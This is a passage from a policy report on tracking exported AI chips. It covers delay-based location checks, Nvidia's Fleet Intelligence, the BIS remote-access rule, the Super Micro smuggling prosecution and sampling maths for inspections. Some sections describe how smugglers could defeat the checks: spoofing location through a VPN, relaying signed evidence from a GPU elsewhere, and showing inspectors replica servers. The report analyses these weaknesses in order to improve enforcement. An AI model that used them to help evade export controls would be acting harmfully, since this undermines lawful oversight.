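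A missing reply is even less informative. The chip may be switched off, broken, in a crate, or behind a firewall that nobody has adjusted. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage. According to Transformer, most smuggling happens then. A chip diverted on the way would never start replying, and to notice this, somebody would need a record of when and where it was due.

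In practice, the check sorts chips into cleared and uncleared. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that even this would help BIS, which currently has "no idea" which chips to investigate first once they are overseas. The check is less helpful the more compliant chips it fails to clear. After some experiments with real network times, IAPS concluded that a check based on the speed of light might fail to clear compliant chips more than half the time.

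If half the chips that aren't missing fail the check, it barely narrows the search. Take the earlier example of a million exported chips, of which 10,000 are missing, and assume that none of the missing chips passes. If half of the other 990,000 fail, BIS has 505,000 chips to explain, and about one in fifty is missing, compared with one in a hundred without the check. If better-placed landmarks cut that failure rate to 5 percent, 59,500 chips remain and about one in six is missing, which is a list worth investigating. Chips also sit together in data centres, so one failing site may account for thousands of them.

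Investigators can also look for sudden changes in a chip's usual reply time, which may mean that the chip has moved or that a network operator has rerouted traffic. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that slowing the replies could make the range of possible locations cover the entire globe, which would itself look suspicious. The design document advises repeating the measurements over hours or days and flagging only chips that fail consistently.

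### The H100 prototype and later measurements

Developers have built a prototype for Nvidia's H100, one of the chips under export control. It uses the H100's built-in ability to attest to its identity. It also uses Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs on Google's servers, for its landmarks. According to Transformer, this suggests that a full system could rent its landmarks instead of building them.

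The prototype shows that an H100 can take part in the exchange, but accounts of it give few results. Avellar and Grunewald call it successful and "rudimentary". The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, cites working H100 prototypes and says the method is accurate to about 50 miles (80 km). Neither these sources nor Transformer report how far off the prototype's estimates were or how often it failed to clear a chip. The prototype therefore does not yet support the advocacy group's 50-mile figure.

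Alpay and Alpay report measurements, though of other hardware. In June 2026 they rented GPUs from cloud companies and tested whether network timing agreed with the advertised locations. They also tested whether the method would reject a list of false locations. For the two later runs they used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices around the world.

| Rented machine | Devices or servers used | Radius of the smallest circle | False locations |
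|---|---|---|---|
| A host in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Rejected nine, accepted Reykjavik |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | Rejected all 11 |
| B200 | 168 | 79 km | Rejected all 11 |

The distance to the nearest measuring device explains much of the difference. One device near the B200 got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which gives the 79 km circle at fibre speed. Combining the measurements put the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and the V100 within 270 km. A 169th device in the B200 run reported a time physically impossible for its registered position, so the researchers discarded that reading. A real system would need measuring devices with verified positions.

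These results are encouraging for ruling out distant countries. They are less informative about borders, because the false locations were scattered around the world, including Sydney and Tokyo in the Sofia run. The B200 run also timed replies from a network port on the host machine, not replies signed by the GPU. It therefore measured how well internet delay indicates distance, and left whether the replies came from the chip to a separate test.

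Academic work on locating other computers points to similar precision. The design document cites one experiment that located computers to within 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks, and another that did about as well in the United States using 450. Both regions have dense, well-connected networks. Export enforcement would depend more on results from Malaysia or Thailand, where routes may be less direct. Nvidia may soon have such data. Its monitoring software also estimates location from delays, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

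### Proving which chip replied

This method assumes that the secret key stays inside the chip. If the key can leave, a fast reply shows only where the key is. James Petrie, a hardware-security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key sits on the silicon itself and is very hard to remove. Tee and Happel are less reassured, because Nvidia's security system was never meant to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. Smugglers have that access, and so would a government that wanted to cheat on a treaty.

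Tee and Happel instead propose identifying the chip by its manufacturing flaws, which differ from one GPU to the next. Their program makes many parts of the chip race to read and increase a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed forms a fingerprint. Before sale, the manufacturer or a regulator would record fingerprints, each for a different random starting number. Later, the server would send the chip one of those numbers and compare the result with the recorded fingerprint.

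They ran the program 480 times on 24 H200 GPUs. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100 percent. That is a good result for a small sample, but they have yet to show that the fingerprint survives years of use, transport or changes in temperature.

Timing is a bigger obstacle. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so p, which was negligible for a signature, now dominates the formula. A 1 percent variation in running time is 29 milliseconds, which at fibre speed shifts the distance estimate by 2,900 km, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognise that the running time must be consistent and that nobody must be able to shorten it. Until both conditions are met, a fingerprint can help show which chip replied but not how far away it is.

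Fingerprinting chips is worth the effort because it could matter more to a treaty than to export enforcement. BIS has little reason to doubt keys that an American company installed, but China would have plenty of reason to doubt them. Fingerprints would let China record the chips itself.

### What the system would cost

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, would cost under $1 million, and that the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. According to Transformer, the second estimate is based on 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each.

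Avellar and Grunewald credit these figures to Brass and Aarne, whose 2024 study estimated a lower cost of under $1 million in total, including several years of maintenance. Brass and Aarne expected a system to need several dozen landmark servers at most, and their "extremely tentative" estimate of running costs was $2,000 to $6,500 a year for each. Most of the gap therefore comes from the number of servers and their price. The larger network seems the safer assumption because many honest chips could fail a check against a distant landmark.

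Even the high estimate of $12.5 million a year comes to $12.50 per chip across a million chips, which is small beside their value. The CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion to China in 2024, or roughly $36,000 to $50,000 each. But the cost estimates cover only firmware and servers. Somebody must also investigate the chips that the system fails to clear, and if there are many, this could easily cost more than the landmarks.

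Sources agree less about how long the method would take to develop. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that the firmware update could take as little as six months, and Avellar and Grunewald list the method among those possible within about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also rates its feasibility as high but allows two to four years. If the longer estimate is right, the Chip Security Act's one-year deadline for a final rule would come before the technology was ready, and exporters would have good reason to choose audits.

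### CSET's assessment

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published the most recent full evaluation, *Tracking AI Chips*, in September 2026 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They judged the available methods by verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and concluded that a centralised delay-based system, with physical inspections to follow up leads, would be the most robust and feasible choice.

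CSET rated timing above other ways of locating a device, as well as above inventory software, video inspections and mail-in inspections, in which owners send in selected chips for examination. Physical inspection also rated well, but CSET expects timing to be more cost-effective and to scale better as the number of chips grows. The scale of smuggling supports that view. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Feldgoise, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. BIS makes too few in-person checks to address smuggling on that scale through inspection.

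CSET expects less overall benefit from location verification than IAPS did. In 2024, IAPS said the method could be "invaluable" to the authorities with relatively little other investment. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and expects the system to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. But it also warns of "significant shortcomings" that limit both the method's effectiveness and its net value, and says these have received too little attention. Both agree that location verification would help enforcement, but CSET's caution fits the evidence better, because false alarms can be expensive to investigate even if the server network is cheap.

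It advises starting flexibly. Each responsible company would choose its own method during a testing period, after which BIS could either mandate the best methods or keep the choice open. A single body would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. CSET proposes that an independent organisation run the servers. The testing period is the valuable part for the testbed claim, provided that companies try delay-based checks during it and publish how often chips fail despite being where they should be.

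### Companies and governments as opponents

Whether such results would apply to a treaty depends on who is trying to defeat the check. IAPS distinguishes three groups: companies that spend little on evasion and fear discovery; shell companies and others that will spend more but still want to stay hidden; and states that have large resources and do not mind being caught. It places most export enforcement against large international companies in the second group. Treaty verification falls in the third, along with the hardest export cases, and IAPS says this group calls for "provably secure" software or hardware.

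Delay-based checks do not meet that standard. A capable opponent might interfere with the network, the chip's key or the landmarks. IAPS accepts that even the best current methods will not locate chips reliably in every case against the two stronger groups. It still expects a check to deter most smugglers, who have to avoid detection every time.

The method is also limited by its precision, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "relatively low". IAPS says that it would have to be accurate to within several kilometres to pick out large clusters of chips. Alpay and Alpay achieved 44 km with the B200, which is easily good enough to exclude another continent but not to show which of two data centres in the same city held a chip. Verifiers would need to know that under a treaty that gathered chips into monitored sites.

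More landmarks near the chips would improve precision, but the other side could reach them there. For export enforcement, the United States can keep its landmarks in friendly countries and check only whether a chip is near one of them. A treaty would need landmarks inside China to locate chips there, and IAPS warns that Chinese agents could tamper with those servers. China would likewise worry about American tampering with landmarks in Virginia.

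## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, from optional tool to condition of supply

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software monitors large numbers of GPUs and estimates their locations from the signal delay between them and Nvidia's own servers. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an option for customers, and on 30 November 2026 said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it. The Chip Security Act is still before Congress, so no law obliges Nvidia to do this. The requirement is the closest thing so far to a working chip security mandate, but a company imposes it and decides who must comply.

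### From maintenance software to a requirement

In December 2025 Nvidia announced an "opt-in, customer-installed service" that would help data centres spot power surges, overheating and failing parts. Nvidia did not mention smuggling in the announcement, and denied that its GPUs contain tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Reuters had revealed the software's location feature the day before. According to the news site Free Malaysia Today, an Nvidia official said the software would estimate location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet services can.

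The general release followed in May 2026. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes it as a free tool for finding idle chips and catching failures early. Two cloud companies, Lambda and IREN, had tried it first. Enforcement began around the start of November. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

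On 30 November Nvidia extended the duty to all "non-US Neocloud providers", this time with the stated aim of combating smuggling and diversion. It also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. The announcement came a week after the board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive and three days before he was due to testify in the Senate, so Nvidia had strong reasons to look strict.

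Nvidia gave no start date, as Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out. Nvidia's statement also did not specify whether neoclouds must enrol chips they already own, or what happens to one that refuses, though the obvious penalty is to stop supplying it. The requirement does not cover American neoclouds or foreign companies that run chips only for themselves. A shell company that imports servers and disappears would also escape it, unless it posed as a neocloud.

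The change of purpose partly supports the backlash claim. A customer who installed the tool in May to watch for overheating was using an export-enforcement tool by December, with no change to the chip. A foreign government now told that the software cannot disable anything might reasonably ask how long that will stay true.

### What the tool collects and what attestation proves

A small program called an agent runs on each machine and sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service, including power use, temperature, memory activity, faults and how busy each GPU is. The agent also lists the machine's hardware and software versions. Nvidia describes it as read-only, meaning that it does not change the machine's settings.

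An owner who controls the machine could falsify most of these readings. Attestation is harder to fake because the GPU signs the evidence. As Nvidia explained at the general release, the agent requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, which the GPU signs using a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. The agent sends the signed measurements to a separate Nvidia service, which compares them with reference values recorded when Nvidia built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs once a day, or whenever the customer asks. The results also record whether the GPU's reply contained the random number sent with the agent's request.

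A pass therefore shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU with approved firmware answered a recent challenge. It does not show where the GPU is, who is renting it or what it is computing.

At release, attestation worked only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence could monitor chips from the previous generation, Hopper, such as the H100 and H200, but could not attest them. A later update extended monitoring to Ampere and Ada Lovelace chips, according to the *Fleet Intelligence* release notes. Without attestation, a chip's serial number is only as trustworthy as the machine reporting it. The H100 prototype showed that such chips can sign a challenge, so the gap lies in Nvidia's software. An Nvidia official said in December 2025 that the company was looking at options for older generations. Those generations matter for enforcement because smugglers can still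 sell the chips.

### Where the location comes from

Each machine's record has fields for city, region, country, latitude and longitude. Nvidia's documentation for the record, *Get inventory report*, does not explain how the service determines them. Its example gives coordinates to four decimal places, or about ten metres, which is far finer than signal delay allows. CSET puts location accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News. Coordinates that exact would more plausibly come from looking up a city or an internet address.

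The record also contains the machine's public internet address. If the service relies on that address to locate the machine, an owner could make a machine in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore by using a VPN or proxy, which passes traffic through a computer somewhere else. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, an expired proposal to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, describes location by internet address as easy to fake this way. Requiring the chip itself to reply quickly would expose the false location.

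Timing helps locate a GPU only if Nvidia times the same message that the GPU signs. In its May description of attestation, Nvidia mentions daily checks but no time limit on the reply. If the two checks run separately, an owner could use an ordinary computer in Singapore to answer the timed signals and forward signed evidence from a GPU in China. Both checks would succeed, but the combined record would wrongly place the GPU in Singapore. Nvidia could prevent this by timing the signed reply, as the designs for delay-based verification do. Until Nvidia confirms that it does this, Fleet Intelligence is better evidence of which chips a customer has than of where they are.

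### Who holds the data and what BIS would see

Nvidia has published the agent's code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone read, change and reuse it (Nvidia, 2026). The agent builds on GPUd, an existing open-source monitor. A suspicious customer or a foreign security agency can read the code to confirm what the agent sends out. But the readings go to a service on Nvidia's own platform, and the agent's code does not show how that service evaluates them. Open code also makes it easier for an owner to alter the agent to report false readings, though the altered agent could not forge the GPU's signature.

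Nvidia stores the data in its cloud for 365 days by default. The *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* says the customer can change this period, so BIS would need to set a minimum retention period if it wanted to investigate a sale from several years ago.

Nvidia says customers can use the tool to verify their products "for BIS audits". A customer can download an inventory report that lists GPU serial numbers, locations, attestation results and the dates each machine joined or left the system. On request, Nvidia signs the report with its own key, so BIS could detect any change the customer made to it afterwards.

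The signature does not show that the report is complete. The customer can limit the report to certain dates, groups of machines or sites, and Nvidia will still sign it. A chip that never joined the system will not appear in any version. To notice missing chips, BIS would have to compare the report with a list of the chips the customer bought. That would again require the kind of register that the Chip Security Act would authorise.

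Owners can also withdraw machines from the service. Nvidia's *Usage*, a guide to running the agent, gives a single command that deletes a machine's credentials and stops it from reporting, which owners may need for ordinary reasons such as retiring old equipment. The agent can also run without a network connection and save its readings to a file. But removed machines still appear in inventory reports with their removal dates, and the system records when each machine last reported. An auditor could use these records to ask where every machine that stopped reporting went. That is a real improvement on not knowing which chips to look for, provided that somebody has a duty to ask.

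### How many chips it covers

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the number is growing. That is about one for every 200 of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten estimate exist worldwide. The comparison is rough, because the estimate includes other makers' chips and the tool accepts some older GPUs that may not count as frontier chips. But even if Nvidia had made only half of the 20.2 million, coverage would be about 1 percent.

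The tool also covers far fewer chips than the 450,000 that, by one estimate, smugglers took into China in 2024 and 2025. Until the requirement takes effect, most enrolled chips belong to customers who chose to join, which a smuggler would have no reason to do. So a low rate of missing chips among them would reveal little about diversion elsewhere.

Fleet Intelligence can probably handle large deployments, since Nvidia developed it partly from its experience running hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud, DGX Cloud. Extending it to foreign neoclouds depends more on whether they agree to install it, and a new BIS rule gives them a reason to.

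### The remote-access rule

On 15 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they cannot buy. BIS explained in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to treat remote access more like physical shipment. The rule took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it already applies while BIS collects comments. The comment period runs to 19 January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

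One part of the rule requires sellers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will supply a significant amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip speed, which is roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. It applies to the combined total of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a large Chinese customer's computing across several buildings.

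The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre starts to supply that much computing to such a company, its owner or operator needs a licence. Owners and operators already doing so have 90 days from 19 November to get one. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

The other part adds a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The text of the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), describes these countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need these licences if the required reports are filed.

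This exemption puts local companies at a disadvantage. An American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian neocloud has to apply for one and wait. That gives the Malaysian company good reason to offer BIS evidence that its chips won't be moved elsewhere. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with a regional hub in Malaysia, complained to Martin that the rule risked "vilifying an entire region" and burdened honest customers who had already passed background checks. But he said his company would gladly use Fleet Intelligence "if this can help us get approved over there by promising to implement it".

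The governments of these countries also have a reason to cooperate, because BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing.

Tracking is therefore likely to spread in Southeast Asia. This is weak evidence that rivals would accept it under a treaty, because the customers are accepting tracking to get chips they cannot easily buy elsewhere. Washington cannot make the same offer to a rival that builds its own chips, or that wants access to American data centres in return.

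Fleet Intelligence also helps much more with the part of the rule about where chips are than with the part about who uses them. It can provide evidence that a chip is still in Malaysia, but the agent collects data about machines, not customers, so it cannot reveal that a Chinese company has rented the chip through a subsidiary. To detect that, BIS relies on sellers and data centres to investigate who owns their clients.

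### Foster's account and Nvidia's public position

Nvidia apparently told a member of Congress that chip tracking could work while its trade association was questioning whether it could. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that they could implement the bill's safeguards. "They never put anything in writing," Foster said, but their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026).

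In public, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". It had also joined a July 2025 letter that, according to Transformer, asked for a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia confirmed Fleet Intelligence could indicate which country a chip was in, but the company would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

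Foster is an interested witness and no document supports the account, but it is still believable. In 2025 Foster had told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. Less than three weeks after the interview, Nvidia announced that it would require its customers to use a location tool. The alleged admission is also modest, because the bill would accept site inspections and company statements as well as signals to the chip. Nvidia could truthfully have said that it could comply without believing that delay-based checks work well.

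Foster did not ask why Nvidia had not adopted such tools voluntarily. He plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. Chinese officials would find it harder to see such a rule as a simple location check.

At the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang went further than Nvidia had a year earlier. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying that Nvidia developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". He also conceded that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China.

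### A seller that checks its own sales

In attestation, an attester produces evidence, a verifier checks it, and a relying party acts on the result. Intel uses these roles in its documentation for machines that combine its processors with Nvidia's GPUs. Intel's and Nvidia's services are independent verifiers in that setup, but Nvidia's service checks the GPU against reference values that Nvidia also supplies. In an export audit, the GPU would be the attester and BIS the relying party. Nvidia, which makes the chip and profits from selling it, would be the verifier.

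Nvidia has a conflict of interest, because each diverted chip it finds may lose it a customer and embarrass it in Washington. American law gives it a reason to investigate anyway. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee quotes export guidance under which a seller that proceeds despite unresolved warning signs risks being found to have had "knowledge" of a violation, and may face a harsher penalty if it deliberately ignored them. Fleet Intelligence will give Nvidia many more warning signs, such as machines that stop reporting or appear in a new city, and so make it harder for the company to claim ignorance. A cautious company might respond by investigating more, or by designing alerts that rarely go off.

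Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, show how much depends on the verifier's judgement. Huang testified that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspecting its data centres, because "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Yet at the same hearing he maintained that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Both statements may be sincere, but a government deciding whether to restrain its own AI programme would want to know what was in the boxes, and Nvidia's belief would not be enough.

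BIS can accept a verifier with mixed motives because it can demand records from Nvidia, send its own inspectors and impose penalties if Nvidia misleads it. China could do none of this to Nvidia's operations in the United States. It would have to trust an American company's keys, reference values and servers, and the United States would be just as reluctant to trust a Chinese company's reports about chips in China. Publishing the agent's code would solve only a small part of this problem, since the disputed judgements happen on the server.

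The practical lessons are likely to transfer better to a treaty. Connecting foreign neoclouds, which differ in their networks and equipment, will show how often machines stop reporting even though their owners have done nothing wrong, how inaccurate location estimates are and how much work each false alarm creates. Treaty designers need those figures, but Nvidia did not promise in its announcement to publish them. The agent's readings of power use and chip activity might also help researchers learn to distinguish training runs from other work, although an owner hiding a training run could alter the readings before they leave the data center.

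## The Super Micro case and the inspection of exported servers

Fleet Intelligence can report only on chips that somebody has switched on and enrolled. BIS depends on inspection for the rest, and the Chip Security Act would also accept inspection from exporters. The most detailed public evidence of how well inspection works against determined smugglers comes from a prosecution of people linked to Super Micro, an American company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips.

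### The charges and where the case stands

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send servers to China without a licence. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice-president of Super Micro. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

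The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers as if for its own use, and that many of them went from American assembly plants to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, then to the Southeast Asian company, and finally to buyers in China. Prosecutors also allege that the group showed non-working replicas to Super Micro's auditors in August 2025, and later set out some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, when the real servers had already gone to China.

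The Southeast Asian company paid $2.5 billion for servers in 2024 and 2025, and news reports often give that figure as the size of the smuggling case. The department does not say that all of the servers reached China, but it alleges that at least $510 million worth did between late April and mid-May 2025. At the $36,000 to $50,000 per smuggled chip implied by the estimates for 2024, that is roughly 10,000 to 14,000 chips. Barnett puts the lower end of a frontier training run at 10,000 chips, so a few weeks of shipments could have supplied one such run.

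Much of this is still allegation. *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. The plea covered four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, and the court will sentence Sun in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The plea does not settle the case against anyone else. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Fortune (2026) reports that the trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027.

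On 8 December prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen. They allege that Shao financed purchases of Nvidia-based servers for Megaspeed, the Singapore company that Nvidia stopped supplying in 2025, and helped arrange their shipment to China (Scribner 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). On 3 December Jensen Huang had told senators that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Shao and Chang are fugitives, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026).

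Super Micro is not a defendant and says it is cooperating. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024*, reports that a board-led inquiry found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. The company has since received subpoenas or inquiries from a grand jury and BIS, among others.

### Ways to inspect

Avellar and Grunewald rate five kinds of inspection by how established they are, how well they would work and how much access they need. The ratings are their own judgements. Nobody has yet used return requests to enforce export controls.

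| Method | What the inspector does | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Follows a sample of chips through sales and shipping papers | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Site visit | Reads serial numbers at the data centre | Established | High | Invasive |
| Fixed video cameras | Watches the equipment remotely | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
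| Live video walkthrough | Directs an employee who carries a camera | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return request | Tells the owner to send in a particular chip | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |

For comparison, they rate delay-based checks as novel, highly effective and not invasive.

Document tracing starts with a random sample of exported chips. A reviewer traces each chip from the maker to the final data centre, comparing the export licence with invoices, carrier tracking and warehouse receipts. Language models could do much of the reading, so the method is cheap. But owners can forge papers, and once a foreign reseller has the chips, BIS may need another government's help to see any papers. Avellar and Grunewald would limit the method to direct sales by American companies and their subsidiaries, and expect it to work only against cheats of low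 to moderate sophistication.

Inspectors on a site visit can compare the machines with the paperwork if they know what should be there. BIS's licence and export records show how many chips a customer has received, which may differ from what is in the building today. Only data centres in one pre-approved programme must keep inventory logs, and they report to BIS twice a year. Even without a log, an inspector can tell that a small warehouse could not hold or power the thousands of chips its tenant has bought.

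Inspecting by video saves the inspector a journey but gives a dishonest owner more control over what the inspector sees. AI can now generate convincing live video of a compliant data centre. For fixed cameras, Avellar and Grunewald propose a cryptographic certificate inside each camera, which proves which device took the footage, and a second camera that keeps the first in view. In a video walkthrough, the inspector gives unpredictable instructions, such as to open a certain rack or hold up a code. These precautions make it more likely that the video is live and real, but they do not establish that the machines in it work.

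In a random return request, BIS would choose a serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip by an established courier to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. The deadline makes this a location check, because a chip already in China would be hard to bring back in time. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

Owners already remove chips from servers when the chips fail, though they may object to pulling them out of working servers for inspection. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year, or nine in every 2,000. CNAS proposed inspecting one chip in 2,000 each year, which would add about one removal to every nine. This increase is small, though larger than CNAS expected, because it had assumed a higher failure rate. BIS could lend the owner a replacement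 while it examined the original.

### What a sample of 60 chips can reveal

Inspectors rarely have time to check every chip, so they sample. Suppose that a data centre should hold 2,000 chips and 100 of them, or 5 percent, are missing. If inspectors choose one serial number at random, the chance that the chip is present is 0.95. If they choose 60, the chance that all 60 are present is about 0.95^60, so the chance of choosing at least one missing chip is

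1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95.

Inspectors would hardly need a larger sample if the site were ten times as large, because the chance of detection depends on the share of chips missing. Small thefts are much harder to detect. If only 1 percent of the chips are missing, inspectors who check 60 have only a 45 percent chance of finding one missing, and they would need to check about 300 to raise that chance back to 95 percent.

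The calculation assumes that an inspector who asks for a missing chip will notice that it is missing. If the owner can present something else in its place, the inspector must also recognise the substitute. Let q be the chance of doing so. The chance of catching the owner is then

1 − (1 − 0.05q)^60.

The chance of detection is the original 95 percent when q is 1, 78 percent when q is one half, 26 percent when q is one tenth, and zero when q is 0. In that last case, the site would pass a check of all 2,000 serial numbers even if every chip had gone.

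If the owner replaces every server with a fake, copies made in the same way are likely to pass or fail inspection together. A sample of 60 would again catch the owner 95 percent of the time if each fake had an independent 5 percent chance of exposure, but an inspector fooled by the first will probably be fooled by the other 59. Testing one machine properly may therefore be a better use of the inspector's time than reading another 50 labels.

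### Making the chip prove itself

Attestation raises q because it tests something that a label cannot copy. The inspector has the owner switch the chip on and sends it a challenge. A genuine chip's signed reply shows whether it is the one on the list, and a non-working replica cannot reply. Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers first and using attestation to confirm them, because powering up and challenging every chip would take too long.

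The chips named in the charges, Nvidia's B200, H100 and H200, can all do this. But chips in a warehouse are boxed, without power or cooling, so an inspector would have to pick a few and have them set up on a test bench. The inspector would also have to stop the machine from passing the challenge to a genuine chip elsewhere, for instance by disconnecting it from outside networks during the test.

Inspectors would still need to visit unannounced even with attestation, because an owner with notice could borrow genuine chips for the day. But borrowing them costs much more than using replicas, because the owner needs as many real chips as the inspector might ask for.

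### BIS's capacity and the hidden trackers

CNAS reports that BIS made about 1,000 checks in 2021, roughly a tenth of them before granting a licence and the rest after shipment. The checks covered every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts, and AI chips accounted for a small share. In the mid-2020s BIS had roughly 500 to 600 employees, most of them in the United States.

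CNAS calculated that BIS would need about 500 inspections a year for chips alone if there were a million controlled chips abroad, and 5,000 if there were ten million. These numbers are hard to compare with the 1,000 checks because one visit can cover thousands of chips in the same building, whereas a random worldwide sample would send inspectors to hundreds of buildings. Avoiding those visits is the main reason to have owners mail chips in for inspection.

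CNAS estimated that a return programme would cost about $10.9 million a year for 500 inspections and $11.8 million for 5,000. Nearly all of the cost is fixed, mostly salaries for three people at headquarters and one in each of 30 offices abroad. The programme would have taken about 5 percent of BIS's 2023 budget. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for 2027, roughly double the 2023 budget, so a lack of money is a weaker excuse for not running the programme than it was. Congress still has to provide the money, and the programme would need a register of who owns which chip, secure storage at embassies and staff who can recognise a substituted chip. Avellar and Grunewald would start with a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. A recent case supports at least the choice of Thailand. In the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens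 Charged*, prosecutors allege that three people tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips for shipment to China through that country.

None of these inspections covers chips in transit, when most diversion happens. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had used an older investigative tool for this, secretly putting tracking devices in selected shipments of AI servers they considered likely to be diverted to China. Some devices were in the packaging and some were inside the servers.

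A hidden tracker can follow a shipment through a shell company and show investigators where it ends up, which neither a serial number nor a delay-based check can do. But it tracks a box or a server, and the chips can be removed from either. It also works best when the recipient does not know about it, which suits investigators but makes it nearly useless for mutual verification, since a government would regard a rival's secret tracker in its data centre as espionage.

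### What the smugglers have taught

A laboratory trial of location verification would hire experts to extract a key or fake a signal delay. The Super Micro defendants allegedly didn't need to do either, because the inspectors judged the servers by their appearance. A trial would probably have started with a genuine chip, so it would not have tested whether a genuine chip was present.

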